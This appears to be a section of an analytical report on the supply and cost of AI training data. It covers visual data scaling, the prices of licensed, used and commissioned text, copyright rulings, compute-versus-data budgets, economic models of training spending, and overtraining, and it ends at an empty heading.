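It is also uncertain how much visual data a large model needs. Here are three estimates of how the best amount of data grows with compute, C:

| Study | Best amount of visual data grows as |
|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | C^0.63 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | C^0.50 |
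| Wu and colleagues | C^0.31 to C^0.38 |

The studies measured different things. For example, Tong and colleagues' figure is for generating images, while Khandelwal and colleagues' combines the prediction of images and captions. If the highest estimate is right, the best amount of visual data grows much faster than the best amount of text as models get larger. Tong and colleagues calculate that it grows 51 times as much when a model goes from 1 billion parameters to 1 trillion. They found a smaller difference in sparse models.

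Developers cannot make up the difference by repeatedly training a model on the same pictures. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to repeated images and audio, and got R* of 1.0 for images and 1.76 for audio, compared with 15.4 in the best-known fit for text. Repeating an image collection without limit is therefore worth no more than training once on a collection with twice as many different images. Their models were sparse, and sparse models also perform badly when trained on repeated text, so ordinary models might do better.

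### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who worked with Tong and colleagues, has long argued that text is too narrow a source for machines to learn from. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, sets out a calculation that LeCun often uses. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second:

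16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* overstates the point by comparing the child with all the text on the internet. At 4.4 bytes per token, 10^14 bytes is 23 trillion tokens, the size of one developer's training set. The indexed web holds about 20 times as much.

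LeCun argues that a small child understands things that have been hard for language models, such as how objects move and what will happen if someone pushes them, and has learned most of this without reading. Tong and colleagues make the related argument that text is a "lossy compression of reality" that leaves out much of the physics and geometry of the world.

In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun called for world models rather than simply adding video to a chatbot's training data. World models predict what state the world will be in after a given action and can use those predictions to plan. Predicting every pixel of a video works badly because many futures are possible and the model produces a blurred average of them. LeCun instead proposes predicting a simplified description of the scene that leaves out unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of leaves. Disappointing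 results from language models trained on video would therefore be weak evidence about whether this approach can succeed.

The calculation is weaker than it looks because bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much can be learned from it. A child who spends an hour in one room receives billions of bytes, but they show mostly the same furniture. Blind children also learn to talk and reason. LeCun answers in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that they learn through touch, but touch presumably supplies far less data than sight. If so, the amount of sensory data cannot be what matters most.

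The argument for text is that people write down facts that images and recordings often don't capture. A page about the correct dose of a medicine may summarise years of trials with thousands of patients, and no amount of footage of people swallowing pills would reveal the same facts. Law, accounting, history and most of mathematics exist mainly in words and symbols, and much of what people pay chatbots for depends on this kind of knowledge. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that even in videos, nearly all the useful information might be in what people say.

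Hwang and colleagues' results offer a small test of the two views. PIQA, one of their text tests, covers everyday physical tasks, where video ought to help a language model most. The version trained with 155,000 hours of video, about ten times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, scored 72.2 percent, and the version trained without video scored 72.3 percent. The model was small and the test is multiple choice, so a larger model might still gain something.

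## What would it cost to buy or commission more human writing?

Developers who cannot find enough good text on the open web can license books and news archives from publishers, buy second-hand printed books from dealers, or hire people through agencies to write new material. Existing text costs from about a hundredth of a cent to several cents per token, which ranges from little more than the cost of the computing needed to train on it to thousands of times that cost.

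### The price of a token

HarperCollins licenses non-fiction books to Microsoft for AI training at $5,000 a title, split equally with the author, according to a table of deals compiled by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so the price is

$5,000 ÷ 125,000 = $0.04 per token

Licensed books would cost $40 billion per trillion tokens. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That money would buy 1.25 trillion tokens of licensed books, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

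Buying printed books is far cheaper than commissioning new writing. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of books for a secret programme called Project Panama, according to TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books in bulk"), which cites 404 Media. Workers cut off the spines, fed the pages through fast scanners and sent the paper for recycling. At roughly $10 a book, a token costs 0.008 cents and a trillion tokens cost $80 million. Other developers order between 1,000 and 1 million books at a time through ISBNdb, a book-database company, which advertises that books printed before 2022 contain no chatbot text. An executive at the publisher Packt says that developers also offer about $10 a book for a permanent licence to train on it.

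The supply of books is limited, though. ISBNdb lists 111 million. Buying one copy of each at $10 would cost $1.1 billion and yield 14 trillion tokens, if each book held 125,000 tokens of distinct text. The number of distinct tokens is probably much lower, since a catalogue lists many editions of the same work. Even 14 trillion tokens would add only 14 percent to the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good web text, which would delay a shortage by less than two months at the historical growth rate.

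Forum posts cost about as much per token as used books. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and *Will we run out of data?* estimates that Reddit has about 0.6 trillion tokens of text, so a year's access costs about 0.01 cents per token. The fee also covers new posts and use of the text in search.

News is harder to price because the reported terms don't include the amount of text. OpenAI is paying News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. If News Corp's archives held 10 million articles of 800 words each, an illustrative guess, the price would be 2.5 cents per token. Licences like this often cover more than training. Amazon, for example, pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year and can also use the articles in Alexa's summaries.

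To compare these prices with the cost of computing, suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters takes 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so one pass over a trillion tokens costs about $8.3 million. The table also includes Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books, at about $3,000 a book.

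| Source of text | Price per token | Price per trillion tokens | Equivalent in training passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed book, $5,000 | 4 cents | $40 billion | 4,800 |
| News archive, with the guess above | 2.5 cents | $25 billion | 3,000 |
| Anthropic settlement, $3,000 a book | 2.4 cents | $24 billion | 2,900 |
| Reddit, one year's access | 0.01 cents | $100 million | 12 |
| Used book, $10 | 0.008 cents | $80 million | 10 |
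| One pass, 1 trillion parameters | 0.0008 cents | $8.3 million | 1 |

The comparison depends on the size of the model. A model with 15 trillion parameters costs about $125 million per trillion tokens to train, so training it on the used books once would cost more than buying them.

### How copyright law affects the price

A $5,000 licence costs 500 times as much as a used copy of the same book. If owning a copy is enough to train on it lawfully, a developer has little reason to pay the difference. US courts have not finally decided that question.

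In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The ruling still lets companies train on books they acquired legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). While that remains the law, a publisher has little bargaining power over a book in print, because a developer can buy a copy and scan it. The publisher can still charge something for clean digital files and for protection against lawsuits.

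Alsup treated Anthropic's downloads from pirate libraries separately, and those downloads led to the settlement. Another judge gave it final approval on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books, and owners have claimed about 91 percent of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Several people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

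The $3,000 is compensation for past copying, not the price of a licence. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that Anthropic gets no rights to future use and must destroy the pirated files. Anthropic also told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on those files. The payment is four times the legal minimum of $750 per work for ordinary infringement. The maximum is $150,000. For a book of 125,000 tokens, that range is 0.6 cents to $1.20 per token, so losing a lawsuit can cost far more than a licence.

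A later case went the other way. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, used thousands of Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search engine for court opinions. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected its fair-use defence, the first such decision by a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The case differs from the disputes over chatbots because Ross was building a direct competitor to the company it copied from and its search engine did not generate text. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in the chatbot disputes soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

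In the original decision against Ross, the lower court found that the company had harmed Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data and gave that harm considerable weight, as the law professor Matthew Sag explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025). This bears directly on prices. If other courts follow this reasoning, every licensing deal strengthens the case against copying without a licence, because it is evidence of a market that the copying could harm.

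As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The June 2025 decisions on Anthropic and Meta each applied only to the facts of one case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026). Dozens of other suits are pending. In one, filed in July 2026, publishers including Hachette and Elsevier accuse Google of training its Gemini models on books they had licensed to it only for limited uses such as Google Books.

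If the developers lost, used books would be much less useful to them. But $5,000 per book would not necessarily become the standard price. A trillion tokens takes 8 million books, which would cost $40 billion at that price, and few buyers could pay that much. Publishers would have to charge less or sell only a small selection.

### Why text has no standard price

Even if the law were settled, buyers and sellers would struggle to agree on a price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe five arrangements in use. Both work for Open Data Labs, a data company, so they have a commercial interest in how people value data.

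| Arrangement | What the buyer pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit | Each book, song or minute of video | $1 to $4 per minute of video |
| Access licence | Use of a collection for a fixed period | Reddit and Google |
| Service | Labelling or cleaning existing data | Scale AI |
| Commission | New material made to order | Mercor |
| Commons | Nothing | Common Crawl |

A minute of steady speech gives about 190 tokens of transcript, so at the video price, a developer who bought video only for the words would pay 0.5 to 2 cents per token. That is an eighth to a half of the per-token price of a licensed book.

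Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that only seven of 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 pay the people who created the material. They say the other 17, such as those covering text by Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists, reward only intermediaries. Their table doesn't fully support this, because it marks creators' pay in several of those 17 deals as partial or unclear. The 24 also include the Anthropic settlement and the purchase of a whole software company. The general pattern is still believable, because a single writer has too little text to interest a developer and little power to negotiate. Journalists at Le Monde did get 25 percent of their paper's AI revenue, with the help of their union.

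The survey gives several reasons why data is hard to price. Buyers can't judge a collection without reading it, and once they have read it, they can copy it. Reading it also doesn't show whether the seller has the right to sell it. The value also depends on what the buyer already owns. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss about 22 times as much for a developer with 10 trillion tokens as for one with 100 trillion.

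A seller can also sell the same collection of text more than once, which isn't possible with oil or grain. HarperCollins can license a book to five developers, so each can pay much less than the book cost to write. Exclusive rights cost more because the seller gives up the other sales.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing data by how much it improves a model. The buyer trains a small model with and without each source and compares the results. This predicted value better than counting tokens did, but the test was tiny, and the researchers used the same small model to predict value and to measure it. That model was a simple classifier, so its rankings may not hold for a large language model. The pricing formula multiplies the number of tokens by a base price and adds a premium capped at a fixed percentage. If the cap were 100 percent, the best text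 could cost only twice as much per token as the worst, while actual prices for books differ 500-fold.

### Ten million typists

A developer could avoid the difficulties of licensing by paying people to write something new. A footnote in *Will we run out of data?* estimates what this would take. If 10 million people typed 40 words a minute for 8 hours a day, they would write 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The sum is

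10 million × 40 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours × 365 days ≈ 70 trillion words

Using 365 days means that nobody takes a day off. With 250 working days, the total falls to 48 trillion words, or 60 trillion tokens. Pay would also be low, since $300 billion spread over the hours worked in 365 days is about $10 an hour.

The assumed typing speed matters more. Many people can copy text at 40 words a minute, or 2,400 an hour, but writing also takes thought, research and revision. The table shows the effect of assuming 500 words an hour instead, though even that is generous for careful work.

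| Speed, days and pay | Tokens per year | Total wages | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words a minute, 365 days, $10 an hour | 88 trillion | $290 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 40 words a minute, 250 days, $10 an hour | 60 trillion | $200 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 500 words an hour, 250 days, $10 an hour | 12.5 trillion | $200 billion | $16 billion |
| 500 words an hour, 250 days, $30 an hour | 12.5 trillion | $600 billion | $48 billion |

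On the last line, new writing costs slightly more than licensed books, and 10 million people writing for a year produce less than half as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Steady dictation would be quicker and, at $10 an hour, would cost about $0.9 billion per trillion tokens, but the text would ramble.

None of these figures accounts for quality. Ten million people paid to write eight hours a day would mostly repeat what is already on the web. If a developer kept only 40 percent of their writing, the top of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assume for web pages, each usable token would cost 2.5 times as much. Paying by the word would also tempt writers to use a chatbot, and the developer would then be paying human rates for synthetic text. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that hiring writers is unlikely to be an economical way to add much general text for pretraining,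 but might be valuable on a small scale for certain kinds of data.

### Why developers pay experts

Developers already buy that kind of data in large amounts. Mercor, a company founded about three years ago, hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write tasks and model answers for AI laboratories. Its revenue was running at about $450 million a year in September 2025. By mid-2026 it was rumoured to be $2 billion, according to Will Depue's July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*. Depue puts total spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting the laboratories' own efforts.

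At the price of licensed books, $7 billion would buy 175 billion tokens, about half a percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set. Spending that much makes sense only if some text is worth far more per token than ordinary prose.

A small amount of expert writing can give a model a lot of practice if it sets tasks with checkable answers. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and takes five hours to write a 200-token problem with a reliable way to mark the answer. The problem costs $500, or $2.50 per token, about 60 times as much as a licensed book. But in the training method that Khatri and colleagues describe, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and can write up to 229,000 tokens in total. The expert's work can then cost as little as about 0.2 cents per token of practice on the first pass, and less each time the developer reuses the problem. Commissioning 53,000 such problems, the number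 Khatri and colleagues used, would cost $26.5 million. The same money would buy about 660 million tokens of licensed books, which would add 0.002 percent to a training set of 33 trillion tokens.

Experts can also supply knowledge that nobody has published, such as how an accountant deals with an unusual invoice or which steps of an official procedure people skip in practice. Depue argues that such material becomes more valuable as models improve. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. That difference can determine whether a customer still needs a person to do the work, so a developer may pay a great deal for examples that add the last few points of reliability.

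Depue, who has worked at OpenAI, wants data collection on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The effort would begin with a census of what existing data covers and a forecast of what the models of 2030 will still do badly. Laboratories would then license private records, buy companies for their data and persuade important firms to stop deleting files. Depue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which means it would roughly double every year.

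Part of the case is persuasive, since models do tend to be weaker where little material is public. The essay also attributes OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data collection, but it offers no measurements that separate the effect of the data from that of better algorithms or more computing. A reader commenting on the essay objects that companies with valuable records have good reason not to sell them, because the sale could hand their advantage to competitors. The reader suggests that models should instead learn on the job inside each company, without sending what they learn back to the developer.

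### How much of the budget should go on data?

Depue expects laboratories to invest equally in data and computing because both are equally important. That doesn't follow from a scaling law, since the best way to divide a budget also depends on what each input costs. Bryant and Liu, whose law includes a penalty for overfitting, work out an example. Their developer pays a price p for each unique token and a price c for each operation:

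budget = p × U + c × 6ND

U is the number of unique tokens, and D is the total number the model processes in training, counting repeats. The developer chooses U, D and the model's size, N, to make the loss as low as possible. At the best choice, one more dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it pays for a larger model, more unique text or more training on the text already bought.

Bryant and Liu express the price of a token as the number of operations the same money would buy. The labels in the first column are theirs.

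| Price per token, in operations | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Loss | Data's share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| 10^10 (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10^12 (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| 10^13 (expert work) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

When data becomes 1,000 times as expensive, its share of the budget rises from 12 to 86 percent, even though the developer buys about 1/140 as much. The developer also trains a much smaller model for many more epochs, and the resulting model is worse.

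The exact percentages mean little, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants to make the penalty matter at this scale rather than fitting them to experiments. Good evidence for repeating text on a large scale covers only a few epochs, so the 1,250 epochs produced by the formula are not a sensible plan. The budget is 10^22 operations, or about $14,000 at the chip price assumed earlier. At that price, Bryant and Liu's figure for licensed text comes to $1.4 million per trillion tokens, compared with $80 million for used books.

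The budget equation gives a simpler rule that avoids the doubtful constants. Let r be the price of a unique token divided by the cost of one training pass over it, and e the number of epochs. Data's share of the budget is then

r/(r + e)

Data and computing cost the same only when r equals e. For the model with 1 trillion parameters, r is about 10 for used books and 4,800 for licensed ones. A developer who trained it for four epochs would spend about 70 percent of the budget on data if all the text came from used books, and over 99 percent if it all came from licensed books.

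In practice, developers get most of their text almost free from the web and buy the rest. Suppose a developer trains the same model for a single epoch on 30 trillion tokens of free web text and a trillion tokens from used books. The books cost $80 million and the computing about $260 million, so data makes up a little under a quarter of the budget. Licensing those books at $5,000 each would instead cost $40 billion, more than 150 times the cost of the computing.

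## How much is it worth spending on a training run when the text is fixed?

Those budgets assume the developer has already decided how large a model to train. A firm that wants to make money must also ask whether a larger training run would bring in enough revenue to cover its cost. Hao and Merrill built a theory of that decision by combining a scaling law with price theory. In their theory, once a firm has used all the text it can get, better chips should lead it to spend less on training.

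### Quality, demand and cost

The theory measures a language model's quality, Q, as the smaller of two terms:

Q = min(aN^α, bD^β)

Here a and b measure how well the training method uses the parameters, N, and the training tokens, D. If the model is too large for its text, adding parameters does not help. Under the Chinchilla law, however, a larger model always lowers the loss a little.

Each customer needs some minimum quality before the product is useful to them. A better model therefore attracts more customers, and the firm can charge more per token:

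P = w × f(Q) − s × I

P is the price, I is the number of tokens sold, and w and s are constants. The function f sets how fast demand rises with quality, Q. In the most generous version that Hao and Merrill consider, f(Q) is Q − 1, so demand rises in a straight line as quality improves. Their default is ln Q, where each improvement adds less than the one before. Going from a quality of 10 to 20 adds 0.7 to ln Q, but going from 20 to 30 adds only 0.4.

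The costs are the usual 6ND operations for training and 2N for each token sold. Dividing by hardware efficiency, H, the number of operations a dollar buys, turns them into money. (Hao and Merrill write E for this, the letter that stands for the loss floor in the Chinchilla law.)

profit = P × I − (6ND + 2NI)/H

For a given model, the most profitable number of tokens to sell is

I* = (w × f(Q) − 2N/H)/(2s)

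This is half the number that would push the price down to the running cost, 2N/H. A firm with no competitors stops there because selling more would lower the price of every token. Putting I* back into the formula gives

profit = s × (I*)² − 6ND/H

### When the firm has used all its text

A firm that wants the highest profit won't pay for parameters that add nothing to quality, so it makes the two terms in Q equal. If D is fixed, the best model size is

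N* = (b/a)^(1/α) × D^(β/α)

Neither H nor anything about customers appears in this formula. When α and β are equal, N* is a fixed fraction of D, and the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter makes it D/20. The training run then costs

6N*D/H = 0.3D²/H

The amount worth spending on a training run quadruples if the supply of text doubles, and halves if chips become twice as good. With 300 trillion tokens, the best model has 15 trillion parameters and takes 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train. At the chip price used for the text budgets, where a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations, that costs $37.5 billion. If H doubles, the firm can train the same model on the same text for $18.75 billion. It could spend the savings on training a model with 30 trillion parameters instead, but in this theory the larger model would be no better and would cost more to run.

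| Text | Best model size | Training cost | Cost after H doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 trillion tokens | 1.65 trillion parameters | $450 million | $230 million |
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | $4.2 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 300 trillion | 15 trillion | $37.5 billion | $19 billion |
| 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | $420 billion | $210 billion |

The last three rows cover the range of estimates for the effective stock, so a tenfold uncertainty about the amount of text becomes a hundredfold uncertainty about how much is worth spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. By this formula, a $500 million run calls for 35 trillion tokens, which is close to the larger training sets that developers disclose, and a $10 billion run calls for 155 trillion.

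Chip costs are also uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed. At 25 percent and $2 per chip-hour, the 300-trillion-token run costs about $61 billion.

The formula finds the best model for a firm that trains on all its text, but it doesn't guarantee that revenue will cover the cost of the run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the $37.5 billion run would take almost a full year's spending at that rate.

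### When the firm still has text to spare

If text is plentiful, the firm can enlarge the model and the training set together. Hao and Merrill prove only upper limits on how fast training spending grows in this case. It grows no faster than H^1.86 if demand is linear and α is near 0.3, and no faster than H if demand is logarithmic.

Leaving out running costs makes the straight-line case simple enough to solve. Revenue is then roughly proportional to Q², so a model 1 percent larger, with 1 percent more text, raises revenue by 2α percent and training cost by 2 percent. At the best size the extra revenue equals the extra cost, which means that

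training cost = α × revenue

The firm should spend about 30 percent of the model's revenue on training it. When chips improve, a larger model pays for itself, and spending rises in proportion to H^(α/(1−α)), or H^0.43, where H is the amount of computation a dollar buys and α is about 0.3.

| Effect of doubling H | Text to spare | All text used |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 64% larger | No change |
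| Training text | 64% more | No change |
| Training spending | 35% higher | 50% lower |

As chips improve, the amount worth spending on a training run rises until the firm has used all its text, then falls. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that there was no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop in the near future. Hao and Merrill consider this consistent with their theory if efficiency keeps growing exponentially and text does not become a constraint.

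### Better use of text raises spending

Hao and Merrill write in their abstract that a firm with limited text should spend less on training as data efficiency improves, but their theorem, which follows from the theory's assumptions, gives the opposite result. If data efficiency rises by a factor of q, the same text can support a model q times as large, and training that model on the same tokens costs q times as much. They also write in their discussion that better hardware shrinks the best model, but in the theorem it changes only the cost.

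If p is the gain in parameter efficiency, the cost with fixed text becomes

0.3D² × q/(pH)

A fivefold gain in data efficiency, which Kim and colleagues estimated in their small experiments, would raise the best amount to spend on 300 trillion tokens from $37.5 billion to about $190 billion. Better parameter efficiency would lower that amount, because a smaller model could do the same job. If algorithms improve both kinds of efficiency equally, the two effects cancel and only the effect of cheaper chips remains. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, which would cut the best amount to spend by a third each year.

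### Has spending grown too fast?

Hao and Merrill compare their upper limits with the fivefold yearly growth of training compute. They assume that H grows 1.37-fold a year and that better algorithms make compute go three times as far each year. With straight-line demand, profit-maximising spending could grow at most 7.59-fold a year, so fivefold growth is within the limit. With logarithmic demand the limit is 4.11-fold, and they conclude that training is growing too fast. The limit matches actual growth when demand falls only slightly short of a straight line.

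The fivefold figure isn't directly comparable with the limits, because it counts operations while the limits are in dollars, and part of the growth in operations comes from cheaper chips. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adjusts for this by dividing 5 by hardware growth of 1.4, which gives 3.57. Epoch AI's own figure for the growth of training costs is 3.5-fold a year, below both published limits.

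The other problem has the opposite effect. In the formula for Q, a multiplies N^α, not N, so if algorithms make compute go three times as far, the product of a and b grows by a factor of only 3^α, or about 1.4. Hao and Merrill let it triple. The next table corrects this and uses Epoch AI's newer figure for chips. The last column comes from solving the theory without running costs, as above.

| Demand | Published limit | Corrected limit | Best growth, solved directly |
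|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 7.59 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Logarithmic | 4.11 | 2.1 | Just above 1 |

Spending is growing 3.5-fold a year, faster than every corrected figure. That doesn't prove firms are overspending, because the theory also assumes that customer demand stays constant, but more people and companies take up these products every year. A firm that should spend 30 percent of revenue on training can triple its spending if its revenue triples.

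Hao and Merrill conclude that the current growth in spending would clearly be too fast for firms that have run out of text. That conclusion is safe within their theory, because even if the whole threefold improvement in algorithms came from better use of text, spending should only double each year under the formula for fixed text (3/1.49 ≈ 2).

### Can a larger model make up for missing text?

The fall in spending depends heavily on the assumption that model size cannot replace text at all. The Chinchilla law gives an elasticity of about 0.75, which allows some substitution, so cheaper chips make a larger model worth training even when the text is fixed. Hao and Merrill suggest using the Chinchilla law in future work, with quality defined as 1 divided by the loss above the floor.

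That version is easy to try if running costs are again left out. Suppose that the 15-trillion-parameter model trained on 300 trillion tokens is the most profitable one at today's prices, and that H then doubles. The corrected Chinchilla constants give these results:

| Theory | Best model size | Training spending |
|---|---|---|
| Size cannot replace text | No change | 50% lower |
| Chinchilla law, logarithmic demand | 1.9 times as large | 7% lower |
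| Chinchilla law, straight-line demand | 2.3 times as large | 17% higher |

With straight-line demand, spending rises until chips are about nine times as good as today's, which takes five and a half years if they improve by 49 percent a year. By then the model has about 180 trillion parameters and gains little from growing further, so spending starts to fall. The theory is probably right that better chips eventually lead to less spending when the text is fixed, but its strict formula makes the fall too early and too large.

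*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al.) estimates that training ever larger models on 300 trillion tokens could keep progress going for three to six more years, at a declining rate. Pushing substitution to this limit would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the balanced run, which would cost $3.75 trillion to $37.5 trillion at today's chip prices.

### Competitors, research and other omissions

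Hao and Merrill assume a single seller. Competition could raise or lower the amount worth spending. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) studies rival firms that adapt the same model for their customers. When price competition intensifies, these firms cut prices and gain less from improving quality, but when quality competition intensifies, they buy more data and charge more. If developers of the largest models behave similarly, Hao and Merrill's theory overstates how much is worth spending under intense price competition and understates it under intense quality competition.

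The theory also treats text as free. A firm that has to pay for each token may stop before it has used all the available text, and it would then train a smaller model at lower cost. In that respect the theory overstates spending on computing. The price of text the firm has already bought doesn't affect the best model size, because that money is spent whatever size the firm chooses.

Holding D fixed has the opposite effect, because it rules out using chips to get more from the same writing. The 300 trillion figure already allows for some rereading, but not for synthetic data. If rewriting doubled the supply of equally useful tokens, the best run would cost four times as much, or $150 billion, plus the cost of generating the text. The theory also omits using chips to train models on problems with checkable answers. Outsiders can't easily add this because, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*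 (2026) points out, developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

That paper also describes a feedback loop in which better models produce more economic value, which pays for more research and computing. Models may speed up research directly too. Hao and Merrill leave out these effects and so understate what a better model is worth to the firm that trains it. It is less clear how the extra research would change the best amount to spend on later training runs, because more efficient use of text would raise it, while better chips or better use of parameters would lower it.

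The cost of working out what to train is missing too. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, compared with 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If the same shares applied to a $37.5 billion run, the whole effort would cost between $166 billion and $390 billion. Spending on experiments probably doesn't grow in proportion to the cost of the final run, but ignoring it makes very large models look more profitable than they are.

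### The profit case for overtraining

Hao and Merrill's formula for quality fixes the ratio of text to parameters, so it cannot describe a firm that trains a small model on extra text to save on running costs. Epoch AI's profit model allows for this because it uses the Chinchilla law, which lets that ratio vary. Using this model, Epoch AI found that overtraining by up to 100-fold can maximise profit.

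The reason overtraining can pay is visible in the total compute that a model uses over its lifetime, N × (6D + 2I). A smaller N reduces both parts, while a larger D increases only the training part. Let φ be training's share of the total. The cheapest way to reach a given loss satisfies

βB/D^β = φ × αA/N^α

If nobody uses the model, φ is 1 and this condition is the ordinary one for compute-optimal training. The more people use it, the smaller φ becomes and the more text the firm should use per parameter. With both exponents at 0.35, the best degree of overtraining is φ^(−1/0.35).

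| Training's share of lifetime compute | Best overtraining | Text for the same training compute | Cost of a run that needs 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1× | $37.5 billion |
| 50% | 7-fold | 2.7× | $5.2 billion |
| 20% | 99-fold | 10× | $380 million |

If customers' use of a model accounts for four-fifths of its lifetime compute, the firm that trains it has reason to overtrain it about 100-fold. Overtraining by that much would take the whole effective stock of text, even for a run that costs less than today's frontier runs.

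Roberts and colleagues found that repeated attempts at a problem strengthen the incentive to overtrain a small model, which means training it on more text than the standard ratio calls for. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the computing that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. If each of those ten has a 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 percent. The firm still needs a way to recognise the correct answer. Roberts and colleagues tested their forecasts by training overtrained models, which beat models trained at the standard ratio when both used the same amount of computing. The advantage survived further training, although overtrained models were harder to fine-tune. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks, so the result may not carry over to the largest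 models.

Demand for generated tokens seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them, according to a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That makes models that need less computing per token more valuable.

Developers overtrain small models the most. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 close to 100-fold. Alibaba trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the compute-optimal amount according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026). At the chip price used here, that run would cost only about $50,000. Training such models takes very little money but a lot of text, though a developer can reuse text it has already gathered for a larger model.

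A firm that has used all the available text to overtrain a model can still improve it by making it larger, but then it loses the low running costs that made overtraining attractive. On 300 trillion tokens, a 100-fold overtrained model has 150 billion parameters, and the computing to generate a million tokens costs about $0.42. With 15 trillion parameters, it costs about $42. Both figures understate the cost, because chips work less efficiently when generating text.

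This gives a developer short of text a reason to look for ways to use more compute in training without enlarging the model that customers use. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* describes several designs that do extra computation on each training example but need roughly the same amount to generate text. Distilling an ensemble into one small model has a similar purpose. If such methods work at scale, a firm could benefit from cheaper chips without needing more text or spending much more to run its models.

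## Which has held back frontier models so far: text, chips or power?

Outsiders cannot see how much good unused text OpenAI or Anthropic has left, but a shortage should show up in their results and in what they pay for. Under the Chinchilla law, a developer that has run out of text can still lower its loss by adding compute, though each increase helps less. The clearest sign of a text shortage would therefore be a pretraining loss that levels off while pretraining compute keeps rising. If compute has also stopped rising, a flat loss is not evidence either way. Chip rents should also fall when developers own more chips than they can use to train on their text, unless other work uses the spare chips.

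### The claims that scaling had ended

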